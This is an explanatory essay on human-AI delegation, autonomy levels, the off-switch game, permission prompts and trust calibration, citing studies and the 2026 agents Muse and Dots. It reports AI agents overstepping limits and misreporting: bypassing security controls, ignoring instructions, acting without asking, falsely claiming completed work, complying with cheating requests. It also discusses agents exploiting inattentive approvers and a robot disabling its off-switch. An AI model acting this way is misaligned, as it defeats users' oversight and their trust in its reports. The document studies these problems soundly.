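# Human-AI symbiosis, trust in autonomous decision-making systems, and human oversight

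## Human-computer symbiosis and the levels of machine autonomy

Human-AI symbiosis is a working partnership in which people and AI systems each do the part of a task that suits them better. The idea dates from 1960, when a computer could only follow steps that a programmer had foreseen. An autonomous decision-making system goes further by choosing among options on a person's behalf, and often carries out the choice too. Many such systems are now AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, such as sending email, buying goods or running code. Human oversight means watching, checking, correcting and stopping a system before, during or after it acts. How much oversight a person can exercise depends heavily on how the person and the system divide the work, which people debated long before AI agents were on the market.

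### Licklider's partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it means a close union of two unlike organisms. The fig tree, for example, cannot reproduce without the small wasp that pollinates it, and the wasp's larva lives in the tree's ovary, its only source of food.

Licklider used the word "symbiosis" to exclude two existing arrangements. In one, the machine extends the person's arm or eye, and the person supplies all the initiative and direction. In the other, engineers tried to automate everything, fell short, and kept people to do the remaining tasks. Licklider wrote that the people in such a system "are there more to help than to be helped."

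In Licklider's partnership, people set goals, formulate hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results. They also handle rare situations that no program covers, which matter because their small probabilities can add up to a large one. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests them against data, runs simulations, plots graphs and does the clerical work that fills the time between decisions. It may also evaluate simple courses of action where the statistics allow, and recognise patterns or diagnose faults where it can, though Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in these last two tasks.

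Licklider's evidence for this split was a log he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. In one case he spent several hours converting six experiments on speech intelligibility to a common measure, then needed a few seconds to see the answer. He also found that, to an embarrassing extent, he had been choosing what to attempt by how much clerical labour it would take. He admitted that one man's observations of himself are weak evidence. But if his experience is typical, a machine that takes over the clerical work also changes which goals people pursue, even when people alone choose them.

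Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its functions eventually, but only after "a fairly long interim". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980, which left perhaps five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

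Licklider's analogy of the fig tree and the wasp fits only partly, because the tree and the wasp need each other equally and permanently. His computer needed a person because it could not formulate a problem, and that need shrinks as the machine improves. The person's need for the machine may grow if long use erodes the skill to work without it. Such a partnership can still be productive, but the dependence is mostly on the person's side.

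### Advising, deciding and acting

A system advises when it supplies information or a recommendation and a person makes the choice, and it decides when it makes the choice itself. It acts when it carries out a choice, for example by sending a message or spending money. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), ABC News used an email to show the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot helps a worker draft a reply to a colleague, whereas an agent can receive the colleague's message, infer what the worker would want to say, and send the answer.

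Deciding and acting often go together, but a system can do one without the other. For example, a bank's scoring model can decide a loan application that a clerk then processes by hand, while a standing order pays the rent every month without deciding anything.

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, first tried to describe machine autonomy with a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten levels for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats their scale as the origin of today's autonomy levels. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. Halfway up, it suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the person.

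The trouble with a single ladder is that it hides which part of the work the machine is doing. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore separated four functions that designers can automate, each to a low or high degree independently of the rest:

- information acquisition, or gathering the data;
- information analysis, or working out what the data mean;
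- decision selection, or picking one option;
- action implementation, or carrying it out.

A fare-comparison site automates the gathering of information and most of the analysis, but leaves the traveller to choose and buy the ticket. Software that buys whichever ticket the traveller names automates the action and little else. In these terms, an adviser gathers and analyses information, and perhaps recommends an option. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge the automation of each function first by its effect on the human operator, including workload and awareness of the situation, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. Where errors would be serious, they were more willing to automate the gathering and analysis of information than the choice.

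A person who keeps the final choice has less control than it seems, though, if the machine has also gathered and analysed the information. A traveller who approves the only flight on the screen has formally made a decision, but the software determined which flights were left out and why.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's role. Its running example is a research report on the economics of generative AI, but the same roles fit a more ordinary request, such as booking three days in Lisbon in May for under €900.

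1. Operator. The user plans the trip and opens the airline's website. The agent suggests search terms, summarises the fare rules when asked and fills in a form on command. It carries out nothing that the user has not called for or approved.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They split the work: the user picks the neighbourhood and the hotel while the agent compares flights. The user can see everything the agent is doing and can take over any of it.
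3. Consultant. The agent leads. It plans, searches and books, and comes to the user for preferences, such as whether a dawn departure is worth a saving of €60. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take the controls.
4. Approver. Before the work starts, the user lists the actions that need permission, such as payments. The agent then chooses the flights and the hotel by itself. It returns only for a listed approval, a missing password or a problem that it cannot solve.
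5. Observer. The agent books everything, and if the hotel is full it finds another. The user can read a log of its activity and can press an emergency switch that shuts it all down. The user has no other control.

The biggest step in practice is probably the one from consultant to approver. A consultant tells the agent what sort of hotel they want, while an approver accepts or rejects a hotel the agent has already chosen, or asks for alternatives. The approver's position also looks much like Licklider's half-automated system, with a person on hand to type the password that the machine lacks.

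Licklider's own division of labor falls one level lower, where the user is a collaborator. In the research example, the collaborator still generates the hypotheses and leaves the reading to the agent, much as Licklider proposed. When the user is only a consultant, the agent also formulates the research questions.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with a dozen powerful tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

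*Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys such frameworks and includes an alternative scale by Morris and colleagues, in which higher autonomy becomes possible as AI grows more capable. The terms in the two scales are easy to confuse because Morris and colleagues name the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name the user's. Morris and colleagues' "AI as a consultant" responds only when a person calls on it, so the person stays in charge. When the user is the consultant in Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent leads.

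Feng and colleagues seem right that a developer can hold a capable agent at a low level of autonomy, but their proposed test does not fully separate autonomy from capability. The test runs an agent on a set of tasks, first with no help and then with increasing user involvement, until the agent reaches a chosen success threshold. The least involvement it needs to reach that threshold determines its level. An agent that must stop for permission to pay will fail the unaided round however capable it is, as intended. But an agent designed to run alone will also fail that round if it is too weak to finish the tasks, and will be assigned a lower level of autonomy than it was designed for.

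Some corporate safety rules set their thresholds by what an AI system can do unaided. Suppose one agent can earn money on its own, and another needs its user to click "approve" first. The rules may rate the second agent as safer, even though the risk is about the same if the user approves without much thought.

### Trust, reliance and oversight

That careless click is easier to describe if we distinguish trust, reliance and oversight. Trust is a person's expectation that a system will serve their goals when they cannot fully check it. Reliance is accepting the system's output or letting it act, whatever the person says they believe. Oversight, as defined above, is watching, checking, correcting and stopping the system.

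How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. A traveller who tells a survey that AI agents are unreliable may still approve an agent's booking because the alternative is an hour of comparing fares. Another may think the agent excellent but never use it because an employer requires all bookings to go through a travel office. Researchers therefore need both questionnaires about attitudes and records of behaviour. Neither shows whether the trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand.

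Unlike both, oversight requires the power to intervene as well as attention. The observer in the five-role scheme can watch and stop the agent but cannot correct it. If the agent has booked the right flight and the wrong hotel, a collaborator could change the hotel, but an observer could only shut down the whole job.

Approval counts as oversight only if the user read the booking and compared it with the request. Otherwise it is reliance, and the log will show the same entry either way. Feng and colleagues call approving without looking rubber-stamping and list it among the open problems of the approver's role. They add that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about, and if it wrongly judges an action to be minor, the user never gets to review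 it.

Trust in an agent also tends to reduce oversight of it, because people delegate tasks to save effort and checking uses up the effort saved. But sound trust depends on checking. Someone who never checks has little evidence that the agent is reliable, except that nothing has visibly gone wrong so far.

### Dots and Muse

By late 2026 two of the largest technology companies were offering agents for everyday tasks. Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States. ABC News reported that people message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and that it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for them. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine, in effect a private computer in Meta's data centres, which also stores the user's data. Users can connect their bank accounts and have it pay bills, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal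 Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which work inside ChatGPT. Each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). They can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Both companies' agents can reach a user's email, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

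Muse had more than 500,000 users in its first week, according to The Information, a technology news site. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by late October. Having an account doesn't mean using Muse regularly, let alone trusting it with a bank account, so the number of people who delegate to it must be smaller. Forlini gave no comparable count for Dots but described how OpenAI widened access. At first OpenAI offered Dots only on a $100-a-month plan because they need so much computing power. On 2 December, after making its models more efficient, it added Dots to the $20 plan and opened them to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

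Neither product fits neatly into one of the five levels. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". That user is an approver, as is anyone who buys through Wallet, a ChatGPT feature that completes purchases with the user's approval. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI lists permission settings that range from "Always ask", through allowing the software to read or to take low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions" for some apps. With settings like these, the same person can have different roles with different apps, closely supervising one and barely checking another. Even at the loosest setting, a dot's user is not a pure observer, because they can still message the dot and redirect it.

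The five roles also don't account for tasks that an agent starts without being asked, which both companies advertise. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, and their levels describe what happens after that. OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", and Meta, in *Introducing Muse* (2026), likewise calls its agent proactive. A dot might notice that the internet bill has risen and look for a cheaper deal without any request from the user. The user presumably wants to spend less, but the dot chose the task, and the user may first learn of it when the approval prompt arrives.

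## How a decision is handed to an AI assistant

Delegation means giving an agent the authority to decide and act within stated limits. Suppose a user likes the dot's idea of a cheaper internet deal and tells it to go ahead. The delegation then has five parts, whether or not the user thinks about each of them:

- The goal as stated is "get my internet bill down".
- The unstated preferences are everything else the user cares about. Perhaps they work from home and can't be offline on a weekday, or would pay €3 more to avoid a company that once overcharged them.
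- The permissions are what the agent can reach, such as the user's email, bank card and account with the present provider.
- The limits are the bounds on what it may do with that access: at most €35 a month, say, and no contract longer than a year.
- The asking points are the moments when the agent must stop for approval, for example before it cancels the old contract. It then sends a permission prompt, which is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it.

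Permissions and limits are easy to confuse. An agent without a bank card can't pay at all, but one with a card and a written limit of €35 can still pay €50 if it misreads the limit.

The unstated preferences are the hardest part, because nobody can list them all in advance. The user may not know they mind a two-year contract until they see one. The agent has to guess or ask about whatever the instructions leave out.

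### Formal and real authority

Firms have the same problem with their employees. An employer can't describe every future project in a contract, so the contract settles who will have the right to choose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this right formal authority and contrasts it with real authority, the effective control over the decision, which goes to whoever has the information.

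In their model, a boss and a subordinate look for a project among several that seem identical until someone investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability x, and the subordinate with probability y. An informed boss picks her favourite project and earns B. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which brings her αB on average. The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. Before the cost of her own effort, the boss can expect

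xB + (1 − x)yαB.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6 and y is 0.9. A boss who is informed half the time (x = 0.5) expects a payoff of 77, and the subordinate effectively decides in 45 per cent of cases. If she is so busy that x falls to 0.1, she expects 58.6 and he decides in 81 per cent of cases, even though her formal authority is the same.

An uninformed boss acts reasonably when she approves a subordinate's proposal, because she would do worse by picking a project blindly or doing nothing. The user of an agent that has compared 40 internet tariffs is in much the same position.

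Aghion and Tirole note an exception that seems useful for permission prompts. If some projects would harm the boss, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules those projects out. This works only if she can check the evidence easily. A prompt that shows the contract length and the cancellation fee, with a link to the provider's terms, would let a user check the evidence without repeating the whole search.

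In one model of delegation, a boss gives up formal authority because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. This argument applies poorly to software, which would not obviously put in less effort if its user often overruled it. The case for letting an AI agent decide rests more on saving the user's time.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the boss can stop the project later, at some loss. She steps in only when letting it continue would cause a greater loss. This suits an agent that reorganises a calendar, since the user can move a meeting back, but not one that sends emails.

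### When an agent should ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. A robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can carry out an action, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. An agent about to sign an internet contract can likewise sign, ask first or drop the matter.

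Let u be the value of the action to the user, and let doing nothing be worth 0. Acting without asking yields the average value of the action, E[u]. A perfect reviewer allows the action when u is positive and blocks it when u is negative, so asking yields E[max(u,0)], the average of whichever is larger, u or 0. Since max(u,0) is never below u or 0, its average can't be below E[u] or 0. If the reviewer is perfect and asking has no downside of its own, the agent therefore never does worse by asking than by acting without asking or doing nothing, and it does strictly better than both whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

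Suppose the new contract is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, because the old one may carry a large cancellation fee. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops.

| What the agent does | From good contracts | From bad contracts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without asking | +9 | −5 | 4 |
| Asks a perfect reviewer | +9 | 0 | 9 |
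| Asks a reviewer who catches half of the bad cases | +9 | −2.5 | 6.5 |
| Asks a reviewer who catches half of the bad cases and wrongly refuses a tenth of the good ones | +8.1 | −2.5 | 5.6 |

The catch rate of one half is only an illustration, since what real reviewers catch is a matter for experiment. Even this mediocre reviewer adds 2.5 to the expected value, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption costs the user less than that. More generally, when the agent would otherwise act, it should ask if

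Asking a person to approve an AI assistant's action is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents, minus the expected benefit it loses through wrong refusals, is greater than the burden of asking. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the action would do harm, multiplied by the size of that harm and the rate at which the person catches harmful actions. The expected benefit lost is the chance that the action would do good, multiplied by the size of that benefit and the rate at which the person wrongly refuses good actions.

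If the half-attentive reviewer also wrongly refused 30 per cent of good contracts, asking would lower the expected value even if it cost nothing. If the chance of a bad contract rose to 0.2, signing without asking would be worth −2, so dropping the deal would be better. Asking the same reviewer, with no wrong refusals, would raise the deal's expected value to 3, before subtracting the cost of asking.

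Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled human error by assuming that a person allows an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where β measures how erratic the person is. With β at 10, this person would stop the −50 contract more than 99 per cent of the time, but would also refuse the +10 contract about 27 per cent of the time. The expected value happens to be about 6.5 again, though nearly all of the shortfall now comes from refusing good deals. Under this formula, people rarely err when a lot is at stake. That seems too optimistic for a user reading a prompt on a phone, because a large cancellation fee in the small print is no easier to spot than a small one.

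They also derived a general rule for an agent whose beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of asking is

σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C),

where E[π′] is how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The benefit grows with the agent's uncertainty and with the person's judgment. Their example of someone not worth asking is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the child can't tell whether it is doing it.

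Making the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants can make it safer, but this has a drawback, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out. A very uncertain agent asks so often that it is of little use.

A prompt can also fail because the user sees no reason to act on it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf. The grab is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket has failed. Only the robot's sensors can detect the failure. The operator puts the chance of a failed bracket at 30 per cent, so for her the grab is worth +49 on average. She would let it proceed even if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack may fall even though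 the robot's sensors had detected the fault.

If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would know from the request alone to stop the grab. The robot is also unsure whether she has these priorities, and Tong shows that asking would then be worthwhile if the chance that she does exceeds about 12 per cent. When an agent asks before every trivial step, its user learns nothing from the arrival of a prompt and has to judge each one on prior expectations, much like the operator who trusts her average.

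### An agent with other aims

These calculations assume above all that the agent gains when the user gains. Suppose instead that the agent gains 5 from every contract it signs, good or bad, perhaps because its maker earns a commission. It gets 5 by signing without asking, 4.75 by asking the reviewer who catches half of the bad cases, and 4.5 by asking a perfect reviewer. So the better the reviewer, the less reason this agent has to ask, although the user gains as much from being asked as before. Something outside the agent would have to make it ask, such as a payment system that won't release money without the user's approval.

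The off-switch game also makes the simplifying assumption that the person's answer is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. The game also covers a single decision, whereas an agent may face hundreds.

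*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the game to repeated decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can't override an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati proved that under certain conditions, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't leave the person worse off. The main condition is that a single shared function captures how each side's choices change its own payoff, so that the two sides can't work against each other. They treat this condition as a design requirement, so most of the difficulty falls to the designer, who must set the right costs and penalties.

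Two language models were then trained to play the game on tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and safety violations fell. Because one of the models played the human, the result shows that two trained models can learn when to ask and when to check, but not that a busy person would.

### What people want to keep

Only the user can supply the values for u that the calculation needs, and people value some decisions for reasons other than the outcome. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The 45 scenarios covered nine areas of life, and each person rated one random scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

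Travel scored highest at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Personal finance scored 2.07, physical health 1.95, and mental health and emotional support 1.51. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15 per cent of ratings and none of it in 16 per cent.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. With other factors held constant, one extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.47 of a point more automation. People wanted less automation where they worried that it would make life less fulfilling. Privacy concern was high for finance and mental health, but it made no measurable difference once the other factors were in the model.

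Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps control of the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to work "autonomously" but also wanted to "approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues recommend that designers treat four things separately: how much of the task the AI carries out, how involved the person stays, who leads, and who has final authority.

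Their own coding of the written answers gives this conclusion only modest support. About 66 per cent of answers asked for help or collaboration and 48 per cent asked the AI to do the task itself, but only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Perhaps most people took that right for granted or hadn't thought about it. The respondents, most of whom already liked AI, were also judging imagined agents.

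Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, explicitly offered a middle option between full delegation and rejection. They showed each of 56 engineering students seven of an AI system's answers to questions about short videos, and asked how they would use the system on a similar task. The students chose to use it but verify the result in 58.7 per cent of cases, to reject it in 29.1 per cent and to delegate fully in 12 per cent. Even where they gave the system the highest trust rating, they chose verification in 37 of 64 cases. These were stated intentions, and choosing verification on a form required none of the work of verifying.

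### The email that nobody previewed

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science undergraduates completed five tasks with OpenClaw, a working open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The agent searched files for a payment deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures.

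The students trusted the agent least with the email, where trust averaged 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other four tasks. Their wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the rest. All 20 objected that it had sent the email without showing it to them first. One admitted having told it to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to pause in case they wanted to add or remove something.

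Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. A milder form occurred when the agent saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight of the students.

The assignment check had higher stakes than the email but scored close to the low-stakes tasks. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that the scores depend on whether an action reaches other people and can't be undone. This fits the ask-or-act calculation well. The agent only identified the right file, so the student could still check it before submitting, whereas the last chance to catch a mistake in the email was just before it went out. Reading a short draft also takes very little time.

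The study can't separate these causes, its authors say, because the email differed from the other tasks in several ways. The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect a weaker result. I would put more weight on the scores for wanting to approve, where the gap was much larger.

### Where delegations go wrong

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected failures on a larger scale. They took 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user hadn't expected. They excluded cases where the agent simply wasn't capable enough. The search found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which they sorted into 23 types. Seven of these types correspond closely to parts of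 a delegation:

| Part of the delegation | What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Passed the check but missed the point | 1.9% |
| Unstated preferences | Used far more time or money than the task warranted | 9.1% |
| Permissions | Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Limits | Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Limits | Worked on things outside the task | 7.5% |
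| Asking points | Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asking points | Asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

The most common type, at 15.4 per cent of reports, involved agents that continued to run without making progress. In 10.3 per cent of reports, agents claimed to have done things they hadn't done. These false claims complicate contingent delegation because a user who reviews the work afterwards often starts from the agent's own account of it.

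These shares don't measure how often each failure happens, because people post about what annoys them and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running models at home. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read scenarios for five of the failure types. How often these users had encountered a type of failure was almost unrelated to its share of the Reddit reports.

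The survey also suggests that acting without asking is a worse failure than asking needlessly. Users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5, but considered acting without asking both serious and hard to notice. They rated bypassing security controls the most serious, at 4.24. Across all 23 types of failure, the more serious users judged a failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a correlation of −0.61).

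If that pattern holds in practice, the catch rate would be lowest where the possible loss is largest, the opposite of the assumption in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula for human error. But part of the correlation may come from unfamiliarity, since users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than users who only thought it plausible.

Experience also changed the remedies people proposed. Users who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often proposed clearer instructions or checking the work themselves. One programmer, whose agent had changed more than requested, now reviews the code changes every time instead of trusting the agent's summary.

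### Vague goals and dishonesty

A vague goal can work against the user, but it can also be convenient. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die-rolling game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. American participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned them four extra cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

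About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. The figure was about 75 per cent when they had to give the program an explicit rule for each number on the die, and about 50 per cent when they chose a set of example reports for it to learn from. When they only set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. The first study, with 597 people, required those in the delegation groups to delegate. In the second, with 801 people, delegation was optional, and the pattern was nearly the same among those who delegated.

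The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect a little, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main results held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead.

Most people instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and the results for those instructions were less alarming. About 25 per cent of 390 participants said they had asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for more from a language model than from another person. In this die game and a second game about declaring income for tax, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game.

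The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so the compliance figures may not hold for the agents of late 2026. In the die game, a general reminder about fairness did little to reduce cheating by three of the four. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked best, but someone has to foresee that form of cheating to write the ban. The dial results don't depend on any language model, because the dial ran on a few lines of arithmetic.

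The ask-or-act calculation counts only what an action is worth to the user, and a false tax return may be worth a good deal to the person filing it. An agent that stops to ask could still discourage dishonesty if its question makes the user spell out what they want. Köbis and colleagues didn't test that, but the participants who had to write an explicit rule for every roll were five times as likely to stay honest as those who only set a dial.

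## How trust in an assistant builds up and breaks

Someone who delegates to an agent gives up some chances to catch its mistakes. The management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on trust in people and machines and instead defined trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. This definition separates trust from reliance.

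### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues named three grounds for trusting a person: ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See describe three similar grounds for trusting a machine:

- Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. An agent that has booked ten trips correctly has a good record of performance.
- Process is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation. A user might see that an agent compares internet contracts by their total cost over two years instead of the price in the first month.
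- Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether people are using it for that. A shopping agent looks different once the user learns that its maker earns a commission on every sale.

A machine has no loyalty of its own, so trusting its purpose largely means trusting the people who designed it. The commission-earning agent could complete every purchase and still steer its user towards expensive ones.

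Trust between people often starts with performance and reaches purpose last, but with machines the order can be reversed. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had read what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose, before they had seen much of its performance. A new user of Dots or Muse is in a similar position, with a launch announcement but no track record to judge by.

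Lee and See add two requirements to calibration, the match between trust and reliability. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with an agent's capability. Someone who trusts a mediocre agent almost as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right function at the right time. A user with high specificity might let an agent rearrange a calendar but not negotiate a contract, and might be more careful in a week when an airline's website is faulty.

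### Trust and self-confidence

Whether people hand over a task also depends on how well they think they could do it themselves. In a 1994 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, operators of a simulated plant could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They tended to use the controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to keep manual control when the reverse was true.

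A person can come to rely on an agent without trusting it more, because they have become less sure of their own ability. Someone who has never understood a contract's small print may have an agent they only half trust read it for them. That person would also struggle to notice the agent's mistakes.

Self-confidence can also be poorly calibrated. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another experiment, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust in it and reliance on it more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding the way, than in an unfamiliar one.

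Trust and reliance also affect each other. When people stop using an automatic controller, they stop seeing what it does, and Lee and See think this may be one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a faulty controller improves. People watch a highly trusted system less, so their trust may keep growing even if the system occasionally goes wrong. Of two users who start with slightly different levels of trust, one can end up delegating almost everything and the other almost nothing.

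Trust depends on how predictable faults are as well as how large they are. In the studies that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to work around the constant fault. Early experience also had a lasting effect, so trust held up better when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and improved.

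### A running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this process into a formula. They represent a person's trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. In effect, α is a tally of good experiences and β a tally of bad ones. The model's prediction of the person's trust is the mean of the curve,

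α / (α + β).

Each success adds a weight wₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before the first task. As α and β grow, each new experience changes trust less, so trust stabilizes.

If the system succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f).

If a person weighs successes and failures equally, their trust in a system that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.90, so it is perfectly calibrated. In one illustration, Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. A person with those weights would settle at about 0.78, which is too low if trust should equal reliability. But someone who finds failures especially harmful might have good reason to weigh them more.

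Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. The automatic detector that helped them was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After each of 100 rounds, the participants rated their trust. Guo and Yang gave the model the ratings from the first ten rounds and every tenth round after that, and its typical error in predicting the rest was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139.

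The formula described most participants well, and Guo and Yang call these people "Bayesian decision makers". Four participants, whom they call "disbelievers", reported almost no trust throughout, and the trust of some others, the "oscillators", swung widely. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same three groups among 130 people whose detector was right only 62 to 70 per cent of the time: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators.

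Failures had a larger average weight than successes in Chung and Yang's results (2.57 against 1.64), which seems consistent with the common finding that failures affect trust more. Disbelievers account for most of that gap. Among the Bayesian decision makers, successes had a slightly larger weight than failures (2.21 against 1.88). A failure can still lower these people's trust more than a success raises it, because trust that is already high has little room to increase.

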